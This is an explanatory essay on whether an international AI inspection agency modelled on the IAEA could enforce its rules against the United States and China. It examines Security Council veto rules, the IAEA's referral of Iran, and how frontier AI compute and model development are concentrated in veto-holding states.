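# The Security Council veto and the enforcement of AI agreements against the United States and China

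## Why would an AI agency depend on the Security Council?

An AI agency is a proposed international body that would inspect the development of artificial intelligence and report any state that breaks an agreed limit. As of December 2026, no international organisation has the power to inspect AI developers and refer violations to the United Nations. People who write about how such an agency might enforce its rules therefore draw on other fields, especially nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. When it finds a violation, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can order all UN members to impose penalties.

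This arrangement would be difficult to copy for AI because companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), and both states are permanent members of the Security Council with a veto. A negative vote from either one blocks any Council decision that is not procedural. How much this weakens the nuclear model depends on what the Council contributes to enforcement and how much an agency could do without the Council.

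### What the Council can impose

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent and hold a veto: the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*). The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms.

The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. Under Article 39, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. Article 41 then allows measures short of force, such as interrupting economic relations, transport and communications with a state, wholly or in part, and calling for governments to break off diplomatic relations. If the Council considers these measures inadequate, Article 42 lets it act with air, sea or land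 forces, including by blockade. Article 48 requires member states to carry out the Council's decisions.

The economic measures would probably matter most for an AI agreement. Article 41 as it stands would allow a worldwide ban on selling advanced chips or chipmaking machines to the accused state. After an agency reported a violation, the Council would still have to decide that the violation threatened the peace and then choose a response, and a veto could block either decision.

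The Council also has few means of its own. Article 43 provides for agreements under which states would make armed forces available to it, but Chesterman (2025) points out in *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on technology and international law, that states have never concluded one. Sanctions also depend on national governments. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that each member state puts them into effect at home and reports back to the UN. But the Council can oblige states to act. Without the Council, a few chip-exporting states could still refuse to sell to a violator, but no other state would have a duty to join them.

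### How the IAEA refers a case

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, the agency's chief official, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it at once. The Board must also report the matter to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, a step known as referral.

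Thirty-five states sit on the Board. According to Wasil and colleagues, thirteen hold their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the other twenty-two are elected by the General Conference, the assembly of all the agency's members. Each state on the Board has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority of those voting decides everything except the budget and a few reserved questions.

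The IAEA's own penalties are slight. If a state fails to correct a violation within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference may also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These penalties mostly take back what the agency has given. They suit the agency that the drafters planned in 1956, which would supply its members with nuclear fuel and equipment, but a state that built its programme without help loses little. An AI agency would have even less hold over the United States and China, which have their own laboratories and models and would need hardly anything from it.

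An inspectorate like the IAEA does not itself punish anyone, so it needs another body to enforce the rules. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) therefore concludes that nuclear enforcement often "relies on the preferences of individual nations, especially global superpowers".

Referrals are also rarer and more political than the word "must" suggests. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation reads the Statute as requiring the Board to report non-compliance, and it counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance in the agency's history up to 2022 (VCDNP, 2022). Iran's case shows that the Board can still delay a report. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. According to The Express Tribune (2026), reporting Iran to the Council required a separate resolution, which the Board did not pass until September 2026, about fifteen months later. In the meantime,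 Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities.

The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, diplomats told Al-Monitor (2026), and two of the three states against were Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council. The majority in Vienna could refer the case to the Council despite their opposition, but it could not make the Council's sanctions committee function. The National (2026) reported that same month that the committee, which supervises UN sanctions on Iran, had no chair and no panel of experts. Russia and China dispute the legality of the "snapback", the automatic return of those sanctions in 2025, and this dispute had largely paralysed the committee.

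The nuclear model also differs from its proposed use in which states it constrains. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire them and requires those states to accept IAEA inspection. It imposes no such requirement on the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. Nuclear referrals have therefore always mainly concerned states with no veto of their own. An AI agreement meant to limit the United States and China would apply the same procedure to two of the five states that the nuclear treaty exempts.

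### How the model reached AI

Simon Chesterman, the law professor whose review essay appears above, argued in 2021 for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, brought the idea to a wide audience in May 2023, when its cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an IAEA for "superintelligence efforts", meaning projects to build AI far beyond human ability. Under their plan, as Klein and Patrick (2024) summarise it in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, any company or government pursuing capabilities above a threshold would answer to an international authority, which could inspect and audit it, enforce safety standards and restrict dangerous deployments.

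UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea the following month and again on 18 July 2023, when the Security Council held its first meeting on AI. The permanent members' response was muted, according to The Organization for World Peace's *Secretary General Proposes New UN Agency To Mitigate AI Risks*.

Much of the early criticism was about the technology. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, stressed how different AI is from nuclear technology. Klein and Patrick noted that a bomb programme needs scarce materials and is hard to hide, whereas private companies lead the work on AI, and most of what goes into it, except the most advanced chips, spreads easily. These are doubts about whether inspectors could find a violation, and they would remain even if no state had a veto. Governments also showed little interest. The Global Digital Compact,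 which UN member states adopted in 2024, did not mention an agency, and Chesterman saw "no appetite" for anything as elaborate as the IAEA.

OpenAI returned to the subject on 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Beijing. Its vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. Lehane suggested that the body could resemble the IAEA, according to *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. He said one way to begin would be to connect the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes that other countries are setting up. White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

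SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by July Altman was citing the IAEA again, along with global aviation safety rules and international financial standards. Of these models, only the IAEA was founded with a duty to report violators to the Security Council. Calling it a model therefore leaves open which of its features the new body would share. Lehane's reported remarks were about common safety standards and did not mention penalties. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, UN members are divided over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

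Some designs leave out the Security Council. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead sets up an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, the two leading AI developers. Each would still have a veto, in this case over the decisions of the treaty's technical body.

### The objection

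For any agency that does copy the IAEA's referral procedure, the argument against it runs as follows.

1. The agency can find a violation, but serious penalties have to come through the Security Council.
2. A permanent member can block Council action against itself.
3. Developers build frontier AI mainly in two permanent members, the United States and China.
4. The gravest violations of an AI agreement would therefore come from states that can block the Council's response.

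*Conclusion:* referral fails where it matters most.

Evidence can fairly directly settle the second premise, which concerns the law of the Charter, and the third, which concerns where companies and computing power are located. The first premise describes a choice, since nothing in the Charter obliges the parties to an AI agreement to route all their penalties through the Council. If they provided for other penalties, the conclusion would weaken even with every veto intact. The fourth premise is less secure than the word "therefore" implies, because it assumes that the most capable developers will commit the worst violations. That is plausible if the danger lies in training ever stronger systems, but much less so if it lies in a criminal group misusing a stolen model, since such a group might do great harm from a country without a veto.

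Nobody seems to have published this exact argument. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper about giving researchers and affected communities the power to stop military uses of AI, comes closest. Its appendix on the nuclear regime says that states with nuclear weapons or Council vetoes "can shield themselves or allies from referral and sanctions", which limits enforcement against major powers. It infers that AI governance needs some way to prevent powerful actors from shielding themselves. This covers the first two premises, but the passage does not name the United States or China or discuss where frontier AI is built.

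The appendix also overstates the veto in one respect. A permanent member can veto sanctions, but the Board's vote on Iran shows that it cannot veto a referral by the IAEA. Elsewhere the appendix understates the veto. It lists, as one reason for the nuclear regime's partial success, that sanctions followed referral automatically, without further political negotiation. Under the Charter, however, every sanction needs a new decision by the Council. The appendix adds that no single state could shield a violator, which is hard to reconcile with its own warning about vetoes.

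Wasil gives the example of Syria. After the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the IAEA's counterpart for chemical arms, found Syria in violation in 2021, it suspended some of the country's privileges. Stricter measures stalled in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria. Wasil concludes that great powers can enforce international agreements or block their enforcement, and that an AI agreement would need the support of national leaders. The article does not argue that the United States and China, the two leading AI developers, could each block a case against themselves.

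Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, raises a worry separate from the veto objection. *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written in June 2025 during the bombing of Iran, observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, yet the bombing went on. Brundage favours an AI agency but thinks that on its own it would not tell governments what to do "when someone doesn't want to play by the rules". Iran has no veto, so the point holds for any violator. Even when an inspection report is accurate and widely trusted, governments must still decide how to respond.

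## Can the United States or China legally block action against itself?

The United States and China can each lawfully veto Security Council sanctions against themselves. They cannot veto every earlier step, because a case passes through several Council votes and the UN Charter's voting rule is not the same for all of them. For example, neither state can veto a decision to discuss the case.

### How the Council votes

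Article 27 of the United Nations Charter, in *Chapter V*, sets the Security Council's voting rule. Each of the fifteen members has one vote. A decision on a procedural matter, such as whether to hold a meeting, needs nine votes in favour from any members. Any other decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". That phrase gives the permanent members their veto, although the word "veto" does not appear in the Charter.

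Since the 1940s, the Council has not treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although the phrase taken literally would make it one. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official digest of the Council's early practice, counts sixty-four apparently non-procedural decisions between 1946 and 1954 that passed while at least one permanent member abstained. All five permanent members accepted this practice. A permanent member's absence has not prevented decisions either. The Soviet Union boycotted the Council from January 1950 until the start of August, and in its absence the Council passed resolutions on the invasion of South Korea. The Soviet Union called them illegal, but other members treated absence as a form of abstention. To block a decision, then, the United States or China must vote against it.

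The great powers explained the veto in a joint statement at the San Francisco conference of 1945, which drew up the Charter. They argued that the permanent members carried the main responsibility for keeping the peace and could not be expected to act on a decision they had not agreed to. They said that no single member could prevent the Council from considering and discussing a dispute. The veto would apply to a decision to investigate, because an investigation might start a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement, and the Council might then be unable to turn back without failing in its duty. For an AI violation, this distinction between discussion and investigation matters more than any other in the Council's procedure.

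### The duty to abstain

Article 27 does contain one rule against judging one's own case: "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". The rule applies to decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, where the Council investigates disputes and mostly recommends ways to settle them peacefully, and under Article 52(3), where it encourages states to settle local disputes through regional organisations. It does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, the source of binding sanctions. When the Charter was drafted, the United States and Britain wanted the duty to abstain to cover enforcement as well, but the Soviet Union refused, and the compromise left enforcement out.

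Even within Chapter VI, the duty to abstain is narrow. *In Hindsight* (2014), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, explains that a Council member must abstain only if the decision is not procedural, it falls under Chapter VI or Article 52(3), there is a dispute, and the member is a party to it.

Members have seldom observed the duty to abstain. Security Council Report found only six that had ever abstained while acknowledging the rule, openly or by implication: France, Britain, Egypt, India, Pakistan and Argentina. Britain did so most often, including eleven times in 1947 over a dispute with Egypt. The last case was Argentina's abstention in June 1960, when the Council considered Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. Neither the United States nor China is among the six. The United States came closest in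 1978, when its delegate abstained "in the spirit" of the rule on a resolution about a visit to America by Ian Smith, the Rhodesian leader.

Since then the rule has mostly gone unmentioned, even where it seemed to apply. Sievers and Daws report in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* that when Russia vetoed a 2014 resolution on Crimea, no Council member argued at the meeting that Russia had to abstain, although the resolution used the word "dispute" and urged a peaceful settlement. The duty remains in the Charter, and some governments and scholars want to revive it, among them the lawyer Akira Kato in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* (2025).

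Anyone who invoked the duty to abstain would also have to show that a dispute exists. In 1946 Syria and Lebanon complained to the Council about French and British troops on their soil. Members argued over whether a permanent member could veto a finding that a dispute existed, and the Council decided not to vote on the point. France and Britain denied that there was a dispute but abstained as a courtesy. The International Court of Justice said in 1971 that the duty applies only after the Council has determined that a dispute exists and which members are parties to it. A permanent member that did not want to abstain could try to veto that determination, and the Council has never formally voted on the matter.

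### Who decides what is procedural?

The Charter also does not define which matters are procedural. If members disagree about whether a proposal is procedural, the Council may have to vote on that question, and according to the 1945 statement, the veto applies to this vote too. A permanent member can therefore use what diplomats call a "double veto" to block a proposal that most members regard as procedural. It first votes against treating the proposal as procedural, which makes the proposal substantive, and then votes against the proposal itself.

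In *Eight points on ‘preliminary question’ or ‘double veto’* (2020), Sievers and Daws, who wrote a standard handbook on Council procedure, regard the double veto as a firmly established practice. They prefer the term "preliminary question", which Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* traces to the San Francisco conference. Their article on choosing the UN Secretary-General, *Is the process for recommending an SG a “procedural” or a “substantive” question?*, says that the Council has never required a permanent member to give convincing grounds for claiming that a proposal is substantive.

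The early cases are less consistent than this suggests. The United Nations digest describes five votes between 1946 and 1950 on the preliminary question of whether a matter was procedural. In three of them, a permanent member's negative vote was enough to make the matter substantive. One of these, in 1948, concerned a proposed subcommittee to hear evidence about Czechoslovakia. Its supporters pointed out that Article 29, which allows the Council to set up subsidiary bodies, appears under the heading "Procedure". Eight of the Council's eleven members voted to treat the proposal as procedural, but the French president of the Council ruled that a permanent member's vote against had made it substantive. Six members voted to overturn the ruling, one short of the seven then needed for a decision. The proposal itself then received nine votes but failed because a permanent member voted against it.

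The double veto failed in 1950, when the government in Taipei, which then held China's seat, tried to block an invitation to the People's Republic of China. The Council's British president ruled that the invitation was procedural despite China's vote. When the Chinese representative objected, the president put the objection to a vote. No member voted for it, voted against it or abstained, and the ruling stood. In 1959 another president overrode Soviet objections in a dispute over a subcommittee on Laos. Sievers and Daws think the 1959 case leaves the double veto's present validity somewhat uncertain.

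Under the Council's rules, a president's ruling stands unless the members overrule it, and the presidency rotates monthly. A president hostile to the accused state could therefore try to get a fact-finding body approved over that state's opposition. The attempt could fail, because the other permanent members also rely on the double veto and would have little reason to weaken it.

### A violation in the United States, step by step

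Suppose an AI treaty caps the computing power a developer may use in a single training run. The agency's inspectors find that an American company has gone over the cap, and the US government denies it. The treaty follows the nuclear model, so the agency reports the violation to the Security Council.

| Step | Can the United States veto it? | Must the United States abstain? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency reports the violation | No, unless the treaty gives it a veto inside the agency | No |
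| The Council puts the case on its agenda | No | No |
| The Council orders an investigation | Yes | In principle, if the case is a dispute under Chapter VI |
| The Council recommends that the run stop | Yes | In principle, on the same condition |
| The Council orders the run to stop under Chapter VII | Yes | No |
| The Council imposes sanctions | Yes | No |
| The Council sets up a panel to monitor the sanctions | Yes | No |

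Article 27 of the UN Charter governs voting only in the Security Council, so the agency's own rules determine how it votes on sending the report there. If the treaty's drafters copied the voting rules of the IAEA's Board of Governors, a majority could send the report over American opposition. If they gave the United States a veto inside the agency, it could block the report, although any UN member could still bring the situation to the Council under Article 35.

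The law clearly favours the accusers on only one Council decision, which is whether to put the case on the agenda. This takes nine votes, and Sievers and Daws note that not even the double veto applies to it. Members still often object, because a meeting cannot start until the Council has adopted an agenda. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, by Sievers and Daws, lists nineteen votes on adopting an agenda between 2000 and August 2025. Fourteen of the meetings went ahead, including one in January 2022 on Russia's own troop build-up near Ukraine. In June 2026 the Council again adopted an agenda over the opposition of China and Russia, by 11 votes to 2 with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)*.

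The five proposed meetings that did not win enough votes are more encouraging for Washington. Russia requested four of them. In March 2024, for instance, it wanted the Council to mark the twenty-fifth anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and France and the United States objected. Three members voted for the meeting, none voted against and twelve abstained, so it did not take place. Russia tried again three days later and got six votes. The United States could keep a case about its own AI companies off the agenda in the same way if six other members declined to vote for the meeting. China has the same legal position, but it opposed meetings on human rights in North Korea five times between 2014 and 2024 and lost every vote. These votes concerned different subjects and took place in Councils with different members, and a serious AI violation might draw more support than an anniversary.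 Still, they suggest that the United States would find it easier than China to stop a discussion without a veto.

Once the meeting starts, the accusers would want the agency's chief official to present the evidence. Inviting the official is a procedural decision, which also needs nine votes. In 2018 a proposed briefing on Syria by the UN human rights chief got only eight votes. He gave the briefing immediately afterwards at an informal meeting of Council members, where the formal voting rules do not apply.

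The veto first applies when the Council votes on whether to investigate. In September 1946 a permanent member's negative vote defeated a proposed commission to investigate a Ukrainian complaint against Greece, and the Czechoslovak case shows that even a more modest subcommittee can be vetoed. The duty to abstain would also help most at this stage, since a decision to investigate would normally fall under Chapter VI. But a finding by an international agency is not obviously a dispute between states. If China itself brought a complaint against the United States, a dispute would be easier to show, but China would then be a party too and would also have to abstain. Britain and France would keep their vetoes in either case.

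An AI agreement would depend less on Council investigations than some other treaties do. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so a state that suspects a violation depends on the Council to investigate. An AI agency would already have inspected the site. The accusers would also gain little from having the Council set up a subcommittee as a procedural matter. The subcommittee could collect statements and documents in New York, but it could not enter an American data centre without US permission.

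The accusers would next have to decide how strongly to word a demand that the training run stop. If they frame it as a recommendation for settling a dispute, they can argue that the United States must abstain, but a recommendation is not binding. If they want an order that the United States must obey, they need Chapter VII, where the duty to abstain does not apply. The Council sometimes issues a presidential statement instead of a resolution, but all fifteen members must agree to it, including the accused.

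The United States has an even clearer right to veto sanctions, which also fall under Chapter VII. This is true whether the sanctions target the country or the company, because the veto applies to the Council's decision regardless of its target.

Permanent members can veto a monitoring panel, even though it might seem to be a procedural matter because it is a subsidiary body of the kind that Article 29 describes. On 17 September 2026 the Council voted on extending the panel of experts that was to help monitor the restored sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China voted against and the proposal failed, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The sanctions themselves did not depend on that vote. Britain's ambassador had insisted a week earlier that all UN members were still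 required to carry them out, The National reported.

Sanctions on AI chips or computing services would need constant checking. Even if a future US government abstained and let sanctions on an American company pass, it could still veto the creation of a panel to watch for evasion, or veto the panel's renewal when its mandate ran out.

### What a veto leaves in place

The agency's finding would remain valid after a veto of sanctions, because it does not need the Council's approval and the Council cannot withdraw it. The agency could still publish its evidence, as far as the treaty allowed, and keep inspecting. Governments that accepted the evidence could still respond on their own.

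A veto would also leave room for public debate. The UN General Assembly met to examine Russia and China's veto of the Iran panel two weeks after it was cast, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reported. The Council itself returned to Iran's nuclear programme in late October, after the IAEA's referral. Russia disputed the legality of that meeting, but it went ahead, according to PressTV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026). In such meetings, the accused state has to explain itself to governments whose cooperation it may want on other matters. It is doubtful that this would change the course of an AI programme, since Iran's opponents have had many such debates without settling the case.

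The agency could also apply the penalties in its own treaty, as the chemical weapons organisation did with Syria. An AI agency might suspend a state's vote or exclude it from technical cooperation. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications of AI, and the agency could withhold these from a violator. Losing them might hurt a small country, but it would hardly hurt the United States or China.

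### Why the treaty cannot change the voting rule

The drafters could not solve the problem by writing a stronger referral clause, such as one that requires the Council to impose sanctions within thirty days of a report or bars an accused state from voting. The Council takes its powers and voting rules from the UN Charter, and a separate treaty cannot amend them. Under Article 103, a UN member's obligations under the Charter also prevail over conflicting obligations under any other treaty.

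The Biological Weapons Convention's referral clause lets any party complain to the Security Council about a violation and commits every party to cooperate with an investigation that the Council starts. The Council decides, under the Charter, whether to start one. A proposal during the negotiations for the permanent members to give up their veto over such investigations failed.

An AI treaty could include a promise not to veto investigations, which the biological weapons negotiators left out. If the United States were accused of exceeding the training limit and then vetoed an investigation, the veto would break the treaty, but the Council would still have to count it. The Council can change the effect of a later veto by adopting a resolution in advance, provided no permanent member votes against it. It did this in 2015 with the snapback for Iran. The parties to an AI treaty could ask for such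 a resolution, but the Council would have to adopt it.

The remaining option is to amend the Charter. Under Article 108, two thirds of the General Assembly's members must adopt the amendment, and two thirds of UN members (at least 129 of 193) must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Article 109 allows states to call a general conference to review the Charter, but any change the conference recommends needs the same ratifications.

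States have amended Article 27 once, in the 1960s, when they enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. All five permanent members ratified that change, which left their veto intact. An amendment removing the veto in AI cases would also need all five to ratify it. To block a Council decision, a permanent member has to vote against it in front of the others, but the United States or China could block an amendment just by not ratifying it.

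## How much frontier AI development does the veto cover?

The United States and China together have about four fifths of the world's AI computing power, and their developers release about nine tenths of its notable models. The objection's third premise, that developers build frontier AI mainly in these two states, is therefore broadly true on current figures. It is less certain for companies that train models abroad, and it would be weaker still if an agreement also covered models well behind the frontier.

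### Computing power

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, whose capacity is known as "compute". The best estimates of each country's compute come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The newest, published in October 2026 and presented in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to track chips and adds those that China makes for itself. Customs records are useful because manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explained in the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

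Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) separately estimates who owns the chips. It draws on company accounts, capital spending and analysts' figures, and excludes chips smuggled into China and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI also has an older list of large clusters of linked chips by location. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the list's Chinese figures as a minimum because the data cover China poorly.

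| What Epoch AI estimated | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute received | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Compute owned | End of 2025 | Over 70% (five largest companies only) | Just over 5% |
| Performance of large clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

The American figures agree closely, but China's share depends heavily on what one counts. 何 reported that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. Smuggling adds uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s through 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the 660,000 estimate would raise China's share of owned compute from 5% to perhaps 8 or 9%.

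Compute is also only a rough guide to who is training frontier models. Epoch AI found that the top frontier laboratories do not use much of the world's AI compute, although their share is growing. A country with a small share of the world's AI compute could therefore have enough for a large training run, if it gathered its chips in one place.

### Models and the companies that train them

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counts "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. In 2025 the United States released 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong released one each. Since Hong Kong belongs to China for UN purposes, the United States and China account for 81 of the 89. The count reflects data as of February 2026, and a model whose authors work in two countries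 can appear under both.

OpenAI led the same survey's ranking of organisations for 2025 with 19 notable models, followed by Google with 12, the Chinese company Alibaba with 11, Anthropic with 7 and xAI with 5. Of the twenty organisations listed, only South Korea's LG AI Research, with four models, is outside the United States and China.

Training compute is a better test of frontier development than notability, because a notable model may be far from the frontier. Poleg added up the training compute of the models in Epoch's database, dividing joint projects equally between countries. As of August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of this compute. The figures are estimates because the leading American companies no longer publish details of their largest training runs.

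The most advanced AI developers are mostly American. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier developers in the United States and dozens of strong challengers in China. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang put the American laboratories six to nine months ahead, with roughly seven times China's compute. If "frontier" means only the world's best few models, the premise applies only to the American veto. It applies to China's as well only if the term includes models some months older. An agreement would almost certainly have to cover those models, since the United States would hardly accept a limit that left its main competitor free to catch up.

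### The other permanent members

Britain and France add little to these totals, but both have developers that an AI agency would want to inspect. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, although its parent company is American and Stanford HAI counts its research under Google. France has Mistral AI, which trains its own general-purpose models. Neither country has much compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain's role in AI supercomputing as marginal, and Epoch's list of clusters shows the same for France.

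Stanford HAI's chart of selected countries does not include Russia, and none of the twenty organisations listed is Russian. In an AI case, Russia would be more likely to use its veto to protect another state than to protect itself.

With Britain and France included, permanent members released 83 of the 89 notable models. South Korea and Canada released the other six.

### Which state would be accused?

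National totals rest on the assumption that every training run belongs to one country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where the work takes place. The two can differ widely. Swiss companies, for example, have links to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those positions is located in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies have one position, while four are located in Vietnam. The report adds that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

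Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Anthropic, for instance, gets its compute mainly from Google and Amazon. A state that "holds" frontier AI could therefore be the one where the developer is incorporated, the one where the data centre is located, or the home of the company that owns the chips.

*China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a computing deal that involved four countries. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, used a subsidiary in Singapore to obtain computing from Nscale, a British company, at a data centre in Norway. The subsidiary supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Two thousand chips would be too few for a frontier training run today, but if a much larger deal with the same structure broke the limit in an AI treaty, which state was accused would depend on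 how the treaty assigned responsibility.

| Who is responsible under the treaty | Accused state | Does it have a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| The state where the developer's parent company is based | China | Yes |
| The state where the customer is incorporated | Singapore | No |
| The state where the data centre stands | Norway | No |
| The state whose company owns the chips | Britain, if Nscale owns them | Yes |

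An American company's data centre in a Gulf state would raise the same problem. The company and perhaps the chips would link the data centre to the United States, but the building would be in a state without a veto.

Drafters could try to weaken the veto objection by making the host state responsible. Norway could order the data centre to close or cut off its electricity, and it could not veto a Council decision requiring it to do so. China could still veto that decision, however. The rule would also change little for American developers, since most of the compute that American companies own is in the United States. It would mainly affect Chinese companies that rent computing abroad.

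### The states that supply the chips

Counting models greatly understates how much several states without a veto matter to frontier AI. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a corporate data vendor, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge AI chip manufacturing in 2025 at about 90%, South Korea's at about 6% and the United States' at about 3%. TSMC accounts for nearly all of Taiwan's share. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. South Korea also makes much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies chipmaking equipment and materials.

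The United States is trying to reduce this dependence. TSMC has begun production in Arizona, but Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* (2026) argues that the new American factories still rely on a global supply chain that includes TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix.

The veto therefore protects the states where developers train frontier models, but not the chip supply those developers depend on. The supplier states may not be willing to withhold chips to punish a violation, and Taiwan would be an especially awkward case. It is not a UN member and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory, so a Council order to stop selling chips would not bind its government in the ordinary way.

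### How long will the concentration last?

The veto objection hardly depends on whether China can catch up with the United States, the subject of much of the debate about the AI race. A gain by either country at the other's expense leaves the compute in a state with a veto. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. Such a sale would change the balance between the two countries without moving any compute out of states with a veto. A breakthrough by Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chipmaker, would have the same effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

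The premise would weaken only if frontier development spread to other states, and recent figures show little sign of that. According to 何, the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, more than its average since 2022. Epoch AI found that the five largest American owners increased their share of world compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, new capacity is doubling every nine months, so other countries have to expand very fast just to keep their share.

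Stanford HAI notes that more governments are pursuing "sovereign AI", meaning national control over models and computing, even as large-scale compute remains concentrated. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will own around 15% of global compute, Europe around 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States around 11%. That would leave the United States with about 69%. Together, the United States and China would have about 84%, slightly more than they have now. The forecast relies on planned projects, which may be late or never finished.

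However, percentages can make the rest of the world look weaker than it is. Stanford HAI puts total AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. If 18% of that is outside the United States and China, other countries have about three million H100 equivalents. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has a little over one million, judging by Epoch AI's comparison of it with a Huawei site whose capacity is given in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Other countries would therefore have more than twice the compute of Colossus 2. It is spread among many owners, some of them American, but a determined government or group of governments would not have to start from nothing.

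Open-weight models spread capability more quickly than new data centres do, because their developers publish the trained model and anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it in any country. The best open models are Chinese, so the gap between American and Chinese developers is a fair guide to how far open models trail the leading closed ones. In March 2026 the top American model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). By November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as the United States tightened its controls.

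Even with a nine-month lag, abilities that only a few American companies have today could be available almost anywhere within a year, provided Chinese developers keep publishing their models. An agreement that limits only the most capable systems would still apply mainly to the United States and China. But a dangerous model remains dangerous after a better one appears. If the agreement is meant to address a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack, the number of states where a violation could occur will grow every year, and most of those states have no veto.

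Training methods are also becoming more efficient. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an American open model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly ninety times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its developers achieved this largely by selecting better training data. Cheaper training helps small countries reach a given level of ability, but the leaders can spend their own savings on stronger models. It is therefore more likely to help small countries match older frontier models than to help them catch up with current ones.

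Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres is the most direct way for training to leave the two countries, and the United States is now restricting it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes a Chinese developer that mainly wanted capacity to run its models but also asked about training clusters. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since told its overseas cloud partners to meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. By late November, Asian data centres were looking for American customers instead (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). If Washington relaxed these rules, more Chinese training might move to states without a veto, though the companies would remain Chinese.

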